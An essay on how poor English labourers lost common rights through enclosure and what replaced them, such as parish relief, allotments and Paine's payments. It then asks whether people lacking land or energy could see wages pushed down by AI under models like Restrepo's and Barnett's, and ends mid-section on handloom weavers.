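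In an open village, a young labourer could hope to rent a few strips, graze a cow and add to his holding over time. Lord Carrington, the President of the Board of Agriculture, who introduced Slater's book, thought enclosure had separated farmer from labourer "by a gulf difficult to cross". The average farm grew from about 65 acres in 1700 to about 100 in the north and 150 in the south by 1800, so a man needed far more money to start one. But farms had been growing since long before parliamentary enclosure, and Allen's open-field farms averaged 247 acres, so labourers in many open villages also had little chance of becoming farmers.

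Chambers's point about population is most persuasive here. Where a right belonged to a cottage, only one child could inherit it, and the others would have needed wages whether or not the common survived. The heir clearly lost by enclosure, while his brothers and sisters lost much less. At Burton Latimer, where anyone who lived in a house could graze a cow, all the children of the parish lost something. But if the population had kept growing, the same 800 acres of pasture would eventually have had too many cows, and the parish would have had to limit them.

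Some of these children and grandchildren later found better-paid work in the industrial towns, which may have made them richer than a cottager with two cows. But they could have moved to a town even if their families had kept the use of the common.

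## What took the place of the commons for the poor?

After enclosure, a labourer without work could ask his parish for relief. If he was lucky, a landlord might also rent him a cow plot or an allotment. But parish officers could refuse relief, and a landlord could take back the land. Two writers of the 1790s wanted everyone to receive a share of the country's wealth as a right, but no government adopted their plans.

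### Parish relief

Acts of 1597–98 and 1601 made every parish responsible for its own poor. Overseers collected a property tax, the poor rate, and had to find work for people who could work, apprentice poor children, and give money to people too old or ill to support themselves. A claimant did not need to have owned anything, so relief reached many people who had never had common rights.

A claimant needed a legal settlement in the parish. According to the economic historian George Boyer, an act of 1662 let parishes remove newcomers who seemed likely to need help. After 1795 they had to wait until the newcomer asked for help. If the overseers turned a claimant away, he could appeal to a magistrate, who could order them to pay.

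In the spring of 1795 bread was very expensive, and Berkshire's magistrates called a meeting to set minimum wages for labourers. They met on 6 May at an inn in Speenhamland, but instead of setting wages they urged farmers to pay more and promised to top up the incomes of "poor and industrious" men from the poor rate. When a gallon loaf, weighing nearly 9 pounds, cost 1s, a man was to have 3s a week, and his wife and each child 1s 6d. For every penny that the loaf rose above 1s, the man's allowance went up by 3d, and his wife's and each child's by 1d.

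Suppose a labourer earns 7s a week and has a wife and three children.

| Price of the loaf | Family's minimum income | Wage | Parish pays | Loaves the minimum would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 9s | 7s | 2s | 9 |
| 1s 4d | 11s 4d | 7s | 4s 4d | 8½ |
| 2s | 16s | 7s | 9s | 8 |

The scale protected the family from most of the rise in prices. The parish paid the difference between what the family earned and the amount the scale set, so if the wife made a shilling by spinning, the parish paid a shilling less. If the farmer cut the man's wage to 6s, the parish paid a shilling more and the family still had 9s. The labourer therefore had little to gain by holding out for better pay, and the farmer could cut wages without losing his workers.

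Two shillings a week would have come to £5 4s over a year, almost as much as the cow, fuel and gleaning were worth in the family budget for 1790. But few families can have received it all year. Boyer finds that magistrates usually brought in allowance scales like Speenhamland's when food was expensive, as in 1795–96 and 1800–01, and withdrew them when prices fell. In ordinary years many southern parishes gave regular allowances only to labourers with four or more young children. Older histories, by contrast, describe the Speenhamland system as a permanent feature of village life until 1834.

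### Did relief make up for the commons?

Spending on relief per person more than doubled in real terms between about 1750 and 1803. In the south and east, men made up about a third of the people on relief in 1760 and nearly two-thirds in 1820.

Boyer argues that southern families needed more parish relief because they had lost other income. Farmers who switched to growing more grain had less work to offer in winter. Spinning and other cottage industries declined, so women and children earned less. Some families also lost land on which they had grown food or grazed animals. Econlib's *Politics and Welfare* gives the same three causes. On this view, parish relief partly replaced what families had once got from common land and cottage industry.

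Boyer later came to doubt that enclosure had mattered much, because Shaw-Taylor and the Clarks had found so few labourers with common rights. The geography supports that doubt. Spending on poor relief was especially high in Oxfordshire, Berkshire, Essex, Suffolk and Sussex. By Slater's count, acts that enclosed open fields covered about 46 per cent of Oxfordshire and 26 per cent of Berkshire, but only about 2 per cent of Essex and of Sussex. Although the count leaves out acts that enclosed only waste, parliamentary enclosure can hardly explain why so many people in Essex and Sussex needed relief. Winter unemployment and the loss of spinning fit all five counties better. Another explanation, from the historian Steven King, is that parishes in the north and the south had different attitudes to welfare.

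Employers also benefited from relief. Suppose a farmer pays a fifth of his parish's poor rate. In winter he lays off a man who earns 7s a week, and over twelve weeks he saves £4 4s in wages. The parish gives the man 6s a week, or £3 12s, and the farmer's share is about 14s. Shopkeepers, craftsmen and family farmers pay most of the rest, and the man is still in the village when harvest comes. Boyer thinks that large farmers, who dominated most rural parish meetings, ran relief partly for this purpose. It would not have worked in a parish like Timworth, where almost nobody else paid the poor rate.

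### The New Poor Law

The cost of relief, and riots by farm labourers in 1830–31, led the government to appoint a royal commission. Its 1834 report recommended ending "outdoor" relief (help for people in their own homes) for anyone fit to work. Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act that year. The act grouped parishes into unions and put three commissioners in London in charge of the rules. By 1839 most rural unions had a workhouse or were building one.

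The reformers wanted relief to be less attractive than the worst-paid job, and they intended the workhouse to make it so. A family that entered the workhouse had to give up its home, and husbands and wives had to live apart. In the poor law unions it covered, an order of 1844 prohibited relief outside the workhouse for men and women fit to work, except in sickness or "sudden and urgent necessity". Relief spending per person fell by 43 per cent between 1831 and 1841.

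Historians disagree about how strictly local officials followed these orders. Some think many unions kept helping unemployed men at home and recorded them as sick. The rules still changed what a farm labourer could count on. Before 1834 he could ask a magistrate to overrule a mean overseer and order a weekly payment, but afterwards the parish could offer him nothing but the workhouse.

According to Slater, the radical journalist William Cobbett saw the poor rate as a kind of common property that belonged to the poor, and thought the new law robbed them of it unless they got the commons back. Slater also found 13 enclosures of waste in which some of the profits went to the poor rate, so a few landowners had accepted the connection between the commons and poor relief. But that connection had no legal force, because Parliament had created the right to relief and could narrow it without compensating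 anybody.

### Fuel allotments

A few enclosure acts set aside land for the poor, often for fuel. An act of 1785 for eight Wiltshire parishes allowed up to ten acres in each. At Earsham in Norfolk, the parish rented out five acres and bought fuel with the income. Slater estimated that no more than about 1 per cent of the acts passed before 1845 set aside any land for the poor.

The safety of land held for the poor as a group depended on its trustees. At Laleham in Middlesex, the commissioners allowed the parish officers to lease out the poor's thirteen acres for sixty years and spend the money on a workhouse.

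Parliament considered a more generous rule in 1796, when the Board of Agriculture drafted a general enclosure bill. The first version gave a fuel allotment to everyone who had actually taken fuel from the waste, whether or not they had a legal right. It also permanently reserved part of the waste so that any labourer over 21 who was settled in the parish could claim a plot and hold it rent-free for fifty years, if he fenced it and built a cottage. A committee of MPs removed the plots and limited the fuel allotment to people with legal rights. A second committee limited it further, to people who had held those rights for ten years, and the bill then failed.

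### Cow plots and Arthur Young

Lord Winchilsea, who had an estate in Rutland, was the best-known example of a landlord giving labourers enough land for a cow. In 1796 he reported that 70 or 80 labourers there kept between one and four cows each. Those who managed well cleared about £4 7s a year per cow, apparently on top of the milk they drank. Some had their own small fields, and others shared a pasture.

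Similar holdings lasted for a century in a few places. In the 1890s, labourers in parts of Leicestershire could rent a cottage, a garden and 3½ acres for £10 a year. A widow with one exceptionally good cow took in £20 from milk and a calf in one year and paid half of it in rent.

Arthur Young once called the benefit of commons to the poor "perfectly contemptible". He changed his mind after collecting evidence in 1800 on 37 enclosed parishes. Labourers had escaped harm in only 12 of them, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. Young wrote in 1801 that a poor man might truthfully say, "I had a cow, and an Act of Parliament has taken it from me". Young concluded that landowners could enclose land without hurting the poor, but that most enclosure acts did hurt them.

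Young proposed spending £20 million to settle half a million families in cottages with land, or £40 for each family. The parish would own the property, so families could not sell it to farmers, as many cottagers had done with their plots. The scheme would give the poor a living outside the wage system, but a family that asked for poor relief would lose both house and land.

The Board of Agriculture employed Young as its secretary but refused to publish his plan as its own. In 1806 he wrote in his diary that the plan "never had the smallest effect except in exciting opposition and ridicule" (quoted in Hammond and Hammond). One later act, passed in 1824, came close to what he wanted. It put the whole common at Potterne in Wiltshire in the hands of the Bishop of Salisbury, the vicar and the churchwardens, who had to let it in small holdings to "poor, honest, and industrious persons". People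 who had taken poor relief for any reason except illness or accident could not apply.

### Allotments

An allotment was a small plot, usually for potatoes and other vegetables. At Long Newnton in Wiltshire, the landowner Thomas Estcourt let land to nearly all of the parish's 32 poor families from 1801. Each family could rent up to an acre and a half, at £1 12s an acre, on a fourteen-year lease. A tenant who took any relief except medical help lost his land. By 1805 the parish's poor rate had fallen from about £213 to £12. Some of that fall must have come from cheaper food, since 1800 was a year of scarcity, and some from the rule, which discouraged tenants from asking for help.

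Few landowners copied him until labourers rioted in 1830. Allotments then spread quickly but unevenly. Tankard, in *'A garden to every cottage'*, reports the official count of 1873:

| County | Allotments | Acres | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiltshire | 15,445 | 4,310 | 0.28 acre |
| Northamptonshire | 16,447 | 4,294 | 0.26 acre |
| Sussex | 2,782 | 519 | 0.19 acre |

*History of Allotments*, published by Allotments4All, gives an estimate of about 243,000 plots by then. That is roughly one for every four men who had worked on farms in 1851, although other people rented allotments too. The historian Jeremy Burchardt thinks allotments did more than anything else to offset the pressures on rural living standards. That may be true, since the poor had so little else, but it would have taken about twelve average plots to feed one cow.

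Plots were small partly because employers wanted them small. In Sussex in the 1860s, people thought an eighth of an acre was the most a man could dig without being too tired for his employer's work. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, supporters of cow plots had likewise aimed to give a labourer enough land to keep a cow but not enough to interfere with his ordinary job.

Many farmers disliked labourers having even small plots. Winchilsea thought the farmers wanted the land for themselves and preferred labourers to depend on them. When Cobbett suggested asking for an acre of waste for each married labourer at Bishop's Waltham in Hampshire, everyone at the parish meeting except the schoolmaster voted against it. Opponents said it would make the men "too saucy" and lead them to want higher wages. Some farmers did let potato ground to their workers, at up to four times the rent they paid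 themselves, and got the soil dug and manured as well.

In East Anglia most allotments came from landlords and clergymen, and Archer (2003), in *The Nineteenth-Century Allotment*, argues that this was one reason farmers resented them. Archer also thinks landlords' wish to prevent unrest and keep some control over the poor mattered as much as economics. The rules at Cranfield in Bedfordshire fit that view. According to *Brief history of allotments in England* (2025), tenants there had to attend church regularly and bring up their families in "a decent and orderly manner", and anyone convicted of a crime lost his plot.

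Allotments could also disappear. In 1832 the Duke of Richmond set aside 11 acres for labourers at Tangmere in Sussex. By 1867 the plots had gone, "abandoned as unnecessary" in the words of an official inquiry. In another part of Sussex in the 1890s, landowners and farmers said that labourers did not want allotments because they had good gardens. Some labourers agreed, but others said they would like an allotment and did not know how to get one.

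### Payment as a right

Thomas Paine, in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), proposed paying people money instead of lending them land. He argued that uncultivated land belonged to everyone because nobody had made it. Farmers then made the land about ten times as valuable, and they deserved to own the value they had added. But nobody could separate the improvement from the land, so owners ended up with both. Paine concluded that they owed everyone else a "ground-rent" for the part they had not created. He insisted that this payment was "not charity but a right", and wanted rich and poor alike to receive it.

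Paine proposed giving everyone £15 on turning 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. The money would come from a tenth of all property, including money and goods as well as land, taken when its owner died. He included property other than land because, he argued, nobody could become rich without living in society.

He started from an official estimate that England's total property was worth £1,300 million. If all of it passed to new owners about every thirty years, about £43.3 million would change hands each year.

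| | Amount |
|---|---|
| 10% of the £30 million left to direct heirs | £3,000,000 |
| 20% of the £13.3 million left to others | £2,666,666 |
| **Yearly income** | **£5,666,666** |
| £10 each for 400,000 people over 50 | £4,000,000 |
| £15 each for 90,000 people turning 21 | £1,350,000 |
| **Left for younger people who were blind or disabled** | **£316,666** |

Paine assumed that a tenth of the people turning 21 would decline the money. He admitted that his plan depended on such guesses. If property had changed hands every 35 years instead of every 30, the income would not have covered the two main payments.

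Paine's £10 pension was more than half of a low-paid labourer's yearly wage. It came to about 3s 10d a week, more than the 3s that the Berkshire magistrates thought a man could live on when the loaf cost 1s. A labourer of 55 could therefore have turned down bad work. His son of 30 would have had only what was left of the £15 he received at 21, which comes to about 10s a year if spread over the years to 50. Paine pointed out that the £15 would buy a cow and some tools, but after enclosure the son would also have needed somewhere to graze the cow.

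Thomas Spence, a radical from Newcastle, thought Paine's plan gave far too much to landowners, and attacked it in *The Rights of Infants* (1797). Paine would have let heirs keep nine-tenths of an estate or a little less, but Spence wanted each parish to own all the land within it and rent it out. The parish would use the rents to pay for public services and divide the rest equally among all its inhabitants, children included, so the son of 30 would also have received a share.

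### How secure was each one?

| | Who could take it away? | Did it depend on behaviour? | Did it keep pace with prices? | Could a person use it to refuse work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common right** | Parliament, usually at the request of the larger landowners. A tenant could also lose it with his cottage | Only on obeying the grazing rules | Yes, because it gave milk and fuel instead of money | Yes, for some weeks |
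| **Poor relief** | Overseers, subject to a magistrate before 1834. Parliament could change the rules | Yes. Claimants had to be willing to work | Mostly, where a bread scale was in force | Rarely |
| **Allotment** | The landlord, when the lease or tenancy ended | Often, including on not taking relief | The crop did, but the rent could rise | For a short time at most |
| **Paine's payment** | Parliament | No | No. The sums were fixed | Yes after 50. Before that, only while the £15 lasted |

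Of the substitutes for the commons, poor relief came closest in value but gave a labourer the least power to refuse a job. At Kibworth Beauchamp, where enclosure had turned the cornfields into pasture, the overseer sent unemployed men from house to house to ask for work. Whoever took a man on gave him food and 6d a day, and the parish added 4d. A man on relief had to accept work on these terms, which a cottager with a cow could have refused.

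## Does the argument that humans gain from trade with AI depend on a secure fallback?

A cottager with a cow could turn down a bad wage because his family could manage without it for a while. Some people think humanity will always be in a similar position with AI, because if trade with AI systems were a bad deal, people could ignore them and go on working for one another as they do now. On this view, AI can't make people as a whole worse off.

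The argument that humans gain from trade with AI works for people who own the land, energy supply and other things they would need to get by without AI, but it gives very little reason to expect gains for anyone who has to rent or buy those things in competition with AI firms.

### A plot of land

The argument rests on *comparative advantage*, a principle usually credited to the economist David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work for which it gives up the least other output.

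Suppose a woman with a plot of land can produce 1 basket of food or 1 report in an hour. In the same hour, an AI system with a similar plot can produce 2 baskets or 100 reports. The AI is better at both, but each basket it grows means 50 fewer reports, while each basket she grows means only 1 fewer.

Say a basket trades for 10 reports. She works eight hours a day and wants 2 reports. On her own, she spends two hours writing them and grows 6 baskets in the other six. If she trades, she grows 8 baskets, exchanges a fifth of one for the 2 reports and keeps 7.8. The AI's operator also gains, because it gets a basket for 10 reports instead of giving up 50 to produce one.

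Both sides gain at any price between 1 and 50 reports a basket. She would never accept less than 1, because she could write the report herself. Economists call living without trade *autarky*. The autarky guarantee is that trade can't leave her worse off than that, however capable the AI becomes.

Now suppose she loses her plot of land. She can still write reports, and an hour's work buys a tenth of a basket of food. A full day's work buys 0.8 of a basket, compared with the 8 she used to grow in a day. If she refuses to trade, she has nothing to eat. Comparative advantage still holds, since 0.8 of a basket is better than none, but it now guarantees only that trade will leave her no worse off than starving.

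Even the tenth of a basket she can buy with an hour's work depends on other people still having plots. At 10 reports a basket, no AI operator would grow food to sell, because they could earn more by having the machine write reports. So she must be buying from a neighbour. If machines had to grow some of the food, the price would rise to 50 reports and her hour would buy a fiftieth of a basket.

### When an AI operator wants the plot

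Suppose she still has the plot, and an operator wants to put a machine on it. The machine writes 100 reports an hour, worth 10 baskets, and costs the equivalent of 7 baskets an hour to buy and run. The operator can therefore pay up to 3 baskets an hour in rent. Someone who grows 1 basket an hour can't match that even by handing over the whole harvest.

Suppose the rent settles at 20 reports an hour, worth 2 baskets. If the woman owns the plot, she now receives twice as much food as she used to grow, without working. If she is a tenant who paid her landlord a quarter of each basket, the landlord collects the new rent. She used to keep three-quarters of a basket for an hour's work and now earns a tenth of a basket. A neighbour who picked fruit along the edge of the plot, which nobody minded, loses the fruit and has no claim to compensation.

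The owner can still lose out if food prices rise. As machines take over more plots, farmers grow less food and it becomes more expensive. Once a basket costs 20 reports, her rent buys only the 1 basket she could have grown herself. Above that price, she would have been better off farming, unless she had set the rent in food or could end the lease.

### What the guarantee requires

The argument depends on people keeping ownership of the resources they need to produce without AI. The tenant in the example does not meet this condition.

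Humans must also be able to trade among themselves, because hardly anyone could live alone on a plot. A nurse's fallback, for example, is a farmer who will pay her in food. She could lose it if a government banned the trade, but also if the farmer switched to a cheaper AI nurse. The farmer would break no law and take nothing that belonged to her. Her fallback therefore depends on other people choosing to keep trading with her.

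The remaining condition is that people can afford the inputs they don't own. Suppose the woman owns her plot but has to buy electricity to pump water, and this costs her a fifth of each basket. If AI firms bid up the price of electricity sixfold, the power for one basket costs 1.2 baskets, so she loses food by farming. She can no longer live off the land, even though her title to it is still secure.

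### Wages tied to the cost of compute

The economist Pascual Restrepo turns the argument into a theorem in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or *compute*. Compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or its price soars. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy and advancing science. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is valuable but not essential for growth.

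Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because the number of people is limited. If only people grew food, machines would produce more and more reports while the food supply stood still, so it would be worth moving some machines to farming. This is consistent with comparative advantage, even though the theory might seem to imply that AI would do some tasks and people the rest. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory never required both sides to specialise completely. When one side is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

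At that point a worker earns the value of the compute she saves. In the plot example, the woman grows a basket in an hour and a machine grows one in half an hour, so leaving land rent aside, she earns the value of half an hour of machine time for each hour she farms. Without the plot, she spends the hour writing a report that a machine could write in 36 seconds, so she earns the value of 36 seconds of machine time. Restrepo's model doesn't include land, so no worker in it can lose earnings by losing a plot.

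Some inessential work may still be done entirely by humans. Wages for this work would be lower than the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers, since otherwise firms would automate it.

Wages then stop growing with the economy. Suppose replacing everything people do would take 100 units of compute, and each unit of compute produces 1 unit of output.

| Compute | Total output | Wages | Labour's share |
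|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Workers in the last row earn as much as those in the first, but nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

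Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, uses 2024–25 prices to give rough, illustrative wage ceilings for office work that AI can fully take over. If an AI agent needs one high-end chip to match a worker, and the chip rents for $2 an hour, no employer will pay the worker more than $2 an hour. The ceilings range from $1 to $10 an hour for work that needs a frontier model, and from 5 to 20 cents an hour for work that a small model can do. Zhu's wage model does not apply where AI and human workers complement each other.

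A wage of $2 an hour would not necessarily make people poor, because anything made with labour would also become cheaper. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and spends $15 of it on goods that need only labour to make and $5 on rent for land. If AI cuts the cost of all labour to a tenth, she earns $2, the goods cost $1.50, and she has 50 cents left for rent. She is as well off as before if the rent has also fallen to 50 cents. But if AI firms want the land, the rent will still be $5.

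### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before AI. Average wages therefore don't fall either, since the number of workers stays the same. The proof uses a hypothetical in which some workers withdraw into a "no-AGI zone" and work as people used to.

Suppose total wages were 100 before AI and are only 80 in the AGI economy. Suppose also that 1 per cent of the workforce, with the same mix of skills as the whole, is placed in the zone.

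1. Working in the old way, they produce 1 unit, which is 1 per cent of what everyone produced before.
2. The rest of the economy loses 0.8, because in competitive markets employers pay workers what they add to output.
3. Total output therefore rises by 0.2.
4. But competitive markets in the model already get as much output as possible from the available resources, so no rearrangement can raise it.

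The wage total of 80, like any total below 100, must therefore be impossible. Nobody has to set up the zone, because the option of doing without AI is enough to set a minimum for what people earn, as in the example of the plot.

The floor protects workers as a group, but not each worker. The people in the zone have, between them, every skill the old economy needed, so the proof can't rule out that translators lose while plumbers gain. The proof also assumes constant returns to scale, which here means that 1 per cent of the people can produce 1 per cent of the old output. A small zone might not be able to run its own hospitals and factories that efficiently.

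The comparison is also with an economy that has no compute at all. In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefits to workers of moving from today's partial automation to full automation "much less assured". They add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work adds to output.

Restrepo's own account of the transition partly supports the first of these doubts. Total wages rise steadily if compute is the limiting factor. If software progress is the limit instead, people whose skills AI can't yet copy may earn a large premium, which disappears once AI can do the last of their tasks. Total wages can then drop suddenly, though never below their level before AI. Someone who took out a mortgage based on the premium might still be unable to repay it.

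### Adding land to the proof

The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo says that if output depends on any other resource in limited supply, "the logic breaks down", because the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for that resource.

In a small example, 100 people work a fixed area of land. Labour receives two-thirds of the output and landowners one-third, as in the earlier example of enclosure. Then 700 machines arrive, each able to do exactly what a person does. With eight times as many workers on the same land, the standard formula for these shares gives four times the output.

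| | Before the machines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 150 | 600 |
| People's wages | 100 | 50 |
| Machine owners' income | 0 | 350 |
| Land rent | 50 | 200 |

Wages have halved, which the theorem seemed to rule out. But a worker who withdrew into a no-AGI zone would now need a hundredth of the land. She would produce 1.5 units there, as before, but the rest of the economy would lose 2.5 units, because outside the zone her work earns 0.5 and the land earns 2. Total output would fall, so step 4 no longer rules out the lower wage.

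If she owns that land, she does best by leasing it to the machines' owners and earning 2.5 units in wages and rent. If she doesn't own it, she would have to pay 2 units in rent from a harvest of 1.5, so she can't afford the fallback of farming for herself, even if no one forbids it.

Restrepo partly anticipates this in a footnote, noting that combined income from wages and land would still rise, from 150 to 250 in the example, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a whole, but individuals own very different amounts of land. In the example, anyone who owns more than a third of an average share of land gains from the machines, and anyone who owns less loses.

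Restrepo also expects the harm to be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. More energy is plausible, since people can build more power stations. But in the example, wages recover fully only if the supply of usable land also grows eightfold, or if better methods double what the same land and workers produce. Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's results hold only if AI replaces the use of materials, space and energy as well as labour.

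### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) expects scarce resources to matter a great deal, and estimates a roughly 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, rising to roughly 2 in 3 within 100 years.

In the near term, the scarce resource might be ordinary infrastructure. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, but doubling the length of America's railways would be an enormous task. If AI workers multiply much faster than the factories and roads they use, each extra worker adds little, and wages fall. Better technology counteracts this by making everyone more productive, and Barnett thinks it could keep wages up for many years.

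Technology can't improve forever, though. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers to a fixed supply of land and energy pushes wages down, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and the survivors would become scarce enough to earn more. AI removes that floor because wages could fall to the cost of running a machine that does the same job, and Barnett thinks such a machine might eventually need less energy than a person. A large enough number of machines could also make food expensive by using land that would otherwise grow it.

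Barnett responds that comparative advantage shows that people gain from trade, but not that they gain enough to live on. The woman without a plot, who buys 0.8 of a basket with a day's work, is an example.

The argument is much stronger than the probabilities, which are Barnett's personal guesses. Barnett himself says technology is still far from its physical limits, so those limits are unlikely to bring wages down by 2045. The 1-in-3 figure must rest mostly on a possible shortage of infrastructure, which AI could help build faster.

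Barnett is also writing only about wages. People might live well on dividends, state benefits or charity. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare, but accepts that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

### Replies to Barnett and Restrepo

Critics replied to Barnett that AI is a form of capital, and that capital has raised wages since the Industrial Revolution. It has, but most earlier machines still needed people to run them. A machine that does the whole job competes with workers, whether economists classify it as capital or labour. The critics also expected AI to take over work unevenly, with people moving into management and ownership. That could keep wages high for a long time, but only while some work still needs people.

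Others pointed out that data centres can be built where nobody would live or farm, so it would take a great many to make land scarce. This is a good reason to doubt a general shortage of land soon. It is a weaker reason to doubt a shortage of electricity, because a data centre in a desert may draw from the same grid as a farm.

Some critics added that an AI economy would be so rich that a tiny amount of charity could feed everyone. They may be right, but they are conceding that wages might not feed everyone. Anyone whose wages fell short would depend on owning shares or on someone else's generosity.

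*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to Restrepo, offers more hope for wages themselves. It starts from the observation that machines are often bad at physical skills that people find easy. If even one essential physical task stays beyond AI, however much compute is available, the economy will always need people to do it. But if the task merely takes a very large amount of compute to automate, growing compute will eventually be enough, and the result no longer holds.

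### Who gets the gains?

Before Restrepo, Caselli and Manning (2017) proved in *Robot Arithmetic* that better technology must raise the real wage of at least one type of worker if markets are competitive, returns to scale are constant and interest rates don't change. Firms can keep building machines until the machines earn only the normal return, so the gains go to workers, the one input that stays scarce.

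Caselli and Manning recognised that the gains might go to the owners of another scarce input instead of workers, such as a rare earth that robots needed. They also noted that robots identical to people would end the scarcity of labour. In their model, wages and all other prices would then fall to zero, but the model can't describe how an economy would get there. In the example with 700 machines, land stays scarce, so wages fall while landowners grow richer.

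Land can become more expensive even if AI uses none of it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with three kinds of goods: those that AI makes cheaply, ordinary goods, and something in fixed supply, such as land. When AI-made goods get cheaper, people may have more left to spend on land, and they bid up the rent.

Cheaper AI goods can raise or lower land rent, depending on how much more of them people buy. Suppose the economy has resources worth 100, and people always spend as much on land as on ordinary goods. If making AI goods takes 40, that leaves 60 for ordinary goods, so land rent is also 60. If AI goods become so cheap that making them takes only 10, rent rises to 90. But if people respond to the lower prices by buying so much more that making AI goods takes 60, rent falls to 40.

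In Song's model, how much land a person can use depends on the share of the land they own and their share of all other purchasing power. With the spending pattern above, the two shares count equally, so someone with no land and average other purchasing power can afford to use half the average amount of land, whatever the rent. The model leaves out the labour market, so it can't show whether AI would also reduce that person's wages.

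A tax on land could make up for lost wages. In the example with 700 machines, the government could take 50 of the 200 units of rent and divide them among the 100 people. Each person's income would return to 1 unit, and landowners would still have three times as much as before the machines. The tax would not reduce the supply of land, because the supply is fixed.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers taxes on land and energy, since AI needs both and owners can't move land abroad. The paper's model includes neither, so it doesn't estimate how well such taxes would work.

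If the payment didn't depend on having a job, it would also serve as a fallback. A landless worker who turned down a bad offer would still have half a unit to live on, which is half of what she earned before the machines came, for as long as the government kept paying.

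## How far does the comparison between enclosure and AI hold?

Writers compare AI with enclosure in two ways. Some argue that AI companies have fenced off a shared stock of writing and knowledge. The other comparison is that people could lose the means to support themselves without dealing with AI or its owners, much as cottagers lost the grazing for their cows.

The comparison is more useful for livelihoods, because enclosure shows how people can legally be deprived of part of their living without compensation. But landowners who enclosed a common still needed labourers, and the owners of AI may not, so enclosure is a poor guide to how powerful people would treat those whose work they didn't need.

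### The commons of knowledge

Nearly two decades before ChatGPT, the legal scholar James Boyle argued that governments were carrying out a "second enclosure movement" by creating property rights over ideas and information that people had treated as common, or as things nobody could own (*The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain*, 2003). A chapter of his book *The Public Domain* (2008) opens with an old rhyme about a law that locks up anyone who steals a goose from the common but spares whoever steals the common from the goose.

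Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, applies the idea of enclosure to AI. Companies train their models on roughly the whole public internet, including scientific papers, and have paid for very little of it. Williams cites an estimate that training material would be the most expensive part of a large model if companies had to pay the people who produced it. The companies hope to earn trillions of dollars, while the people who wrote the material can so far expect a few billion.

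In *The Enclosure of the Mind*, Timcke is more concerned with skilled workers. A firm that wanted legal or accounting knowledge used to have to hire someone who had it, which gave lawyers and accountants some power over their employers. Timcke describes AI as private infrastructure that uses collective inputs, and it lets the firm rent much of that knowledge from another company.

The main objection to the comparison is that copying a text does not remove it. A family that had grazed a cow on Burton Latimer's wold had to find grass elsewhere after enclosure, but anyone can still read Wikipedia after a company copies it to train a model. Williams accepts that on a narrow view AI leaves the existing commons untouched, but replies that companies are still turning common wealth into private profit. That may be unfair, but it doesn't show that anyone has less to read.

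Williams's better reply is that AI can damage the work that keeps a commons going. Volunteers check each change to Wikipedia or to free software, and AI has made it very easy to send them bad ones. Wikipedia now bans nearly all contributions written with the help of language models. If its editors gave up, the encyclopaedia would decay even though nobody had taken any of its content. Something similar may have happened at Baldon, where cottagers with land gave up their cows after losing the shared bull. So far, though, Williams's evidence is mostly of overworked editors and reviewers, and Williams acknowledges that AI also adds valuable work to the commons, including new mathematics.

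Copying can also hurt a writer without taking anything from her. A translator whose published work helped train a model still has that work, but if the model translates for less, she loses customers and part of her living. That loss is the subject of the other comparison.

### Lawful and uncompensated losses

AI could price people out of necessities without anyone breaking a law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. AI systems, or the firms that run them, outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. As people's share of total spending shrinks, making things for them becomes less profitable, and businesses stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on. Some necessities become expensive and then hard to find, while entertainment and other goods that need little besides computing stay cheap.

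In one respect this would be harder to resist than an enclosure. The promoters of an enclosure had to announce it on the church door, but no notice would warn a household that rising electricity demand was about to make its small business unprofitable. People do, however, have some say over the data centres that use the electricity. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) reports growing opposition to them across the United States, with calls to halt construction from politicians as far apart politically as Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas.

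Compensation is also likely to follow legal title, as it did at enclosure. The largest payment Williams mentions is Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion over its use of books. The volunteers who wrote Wikipedia got nothing from that settlement. Jobs and customers are even less like property than a Wikipedia article. A translator whose clients switch to AI has no legal claim to their business, just as a labourer had no legal claim to the common where he had cut furze for thirty years.

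### The handloom weavers

Cotton is England's clearest case of rising output and falling pay. In 1780, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took about 2,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 better machines had cut this to 300. Weavers still worked by hand, mostly at home, and the plentiful, cheap yarn made them prosperous for about twenty years.

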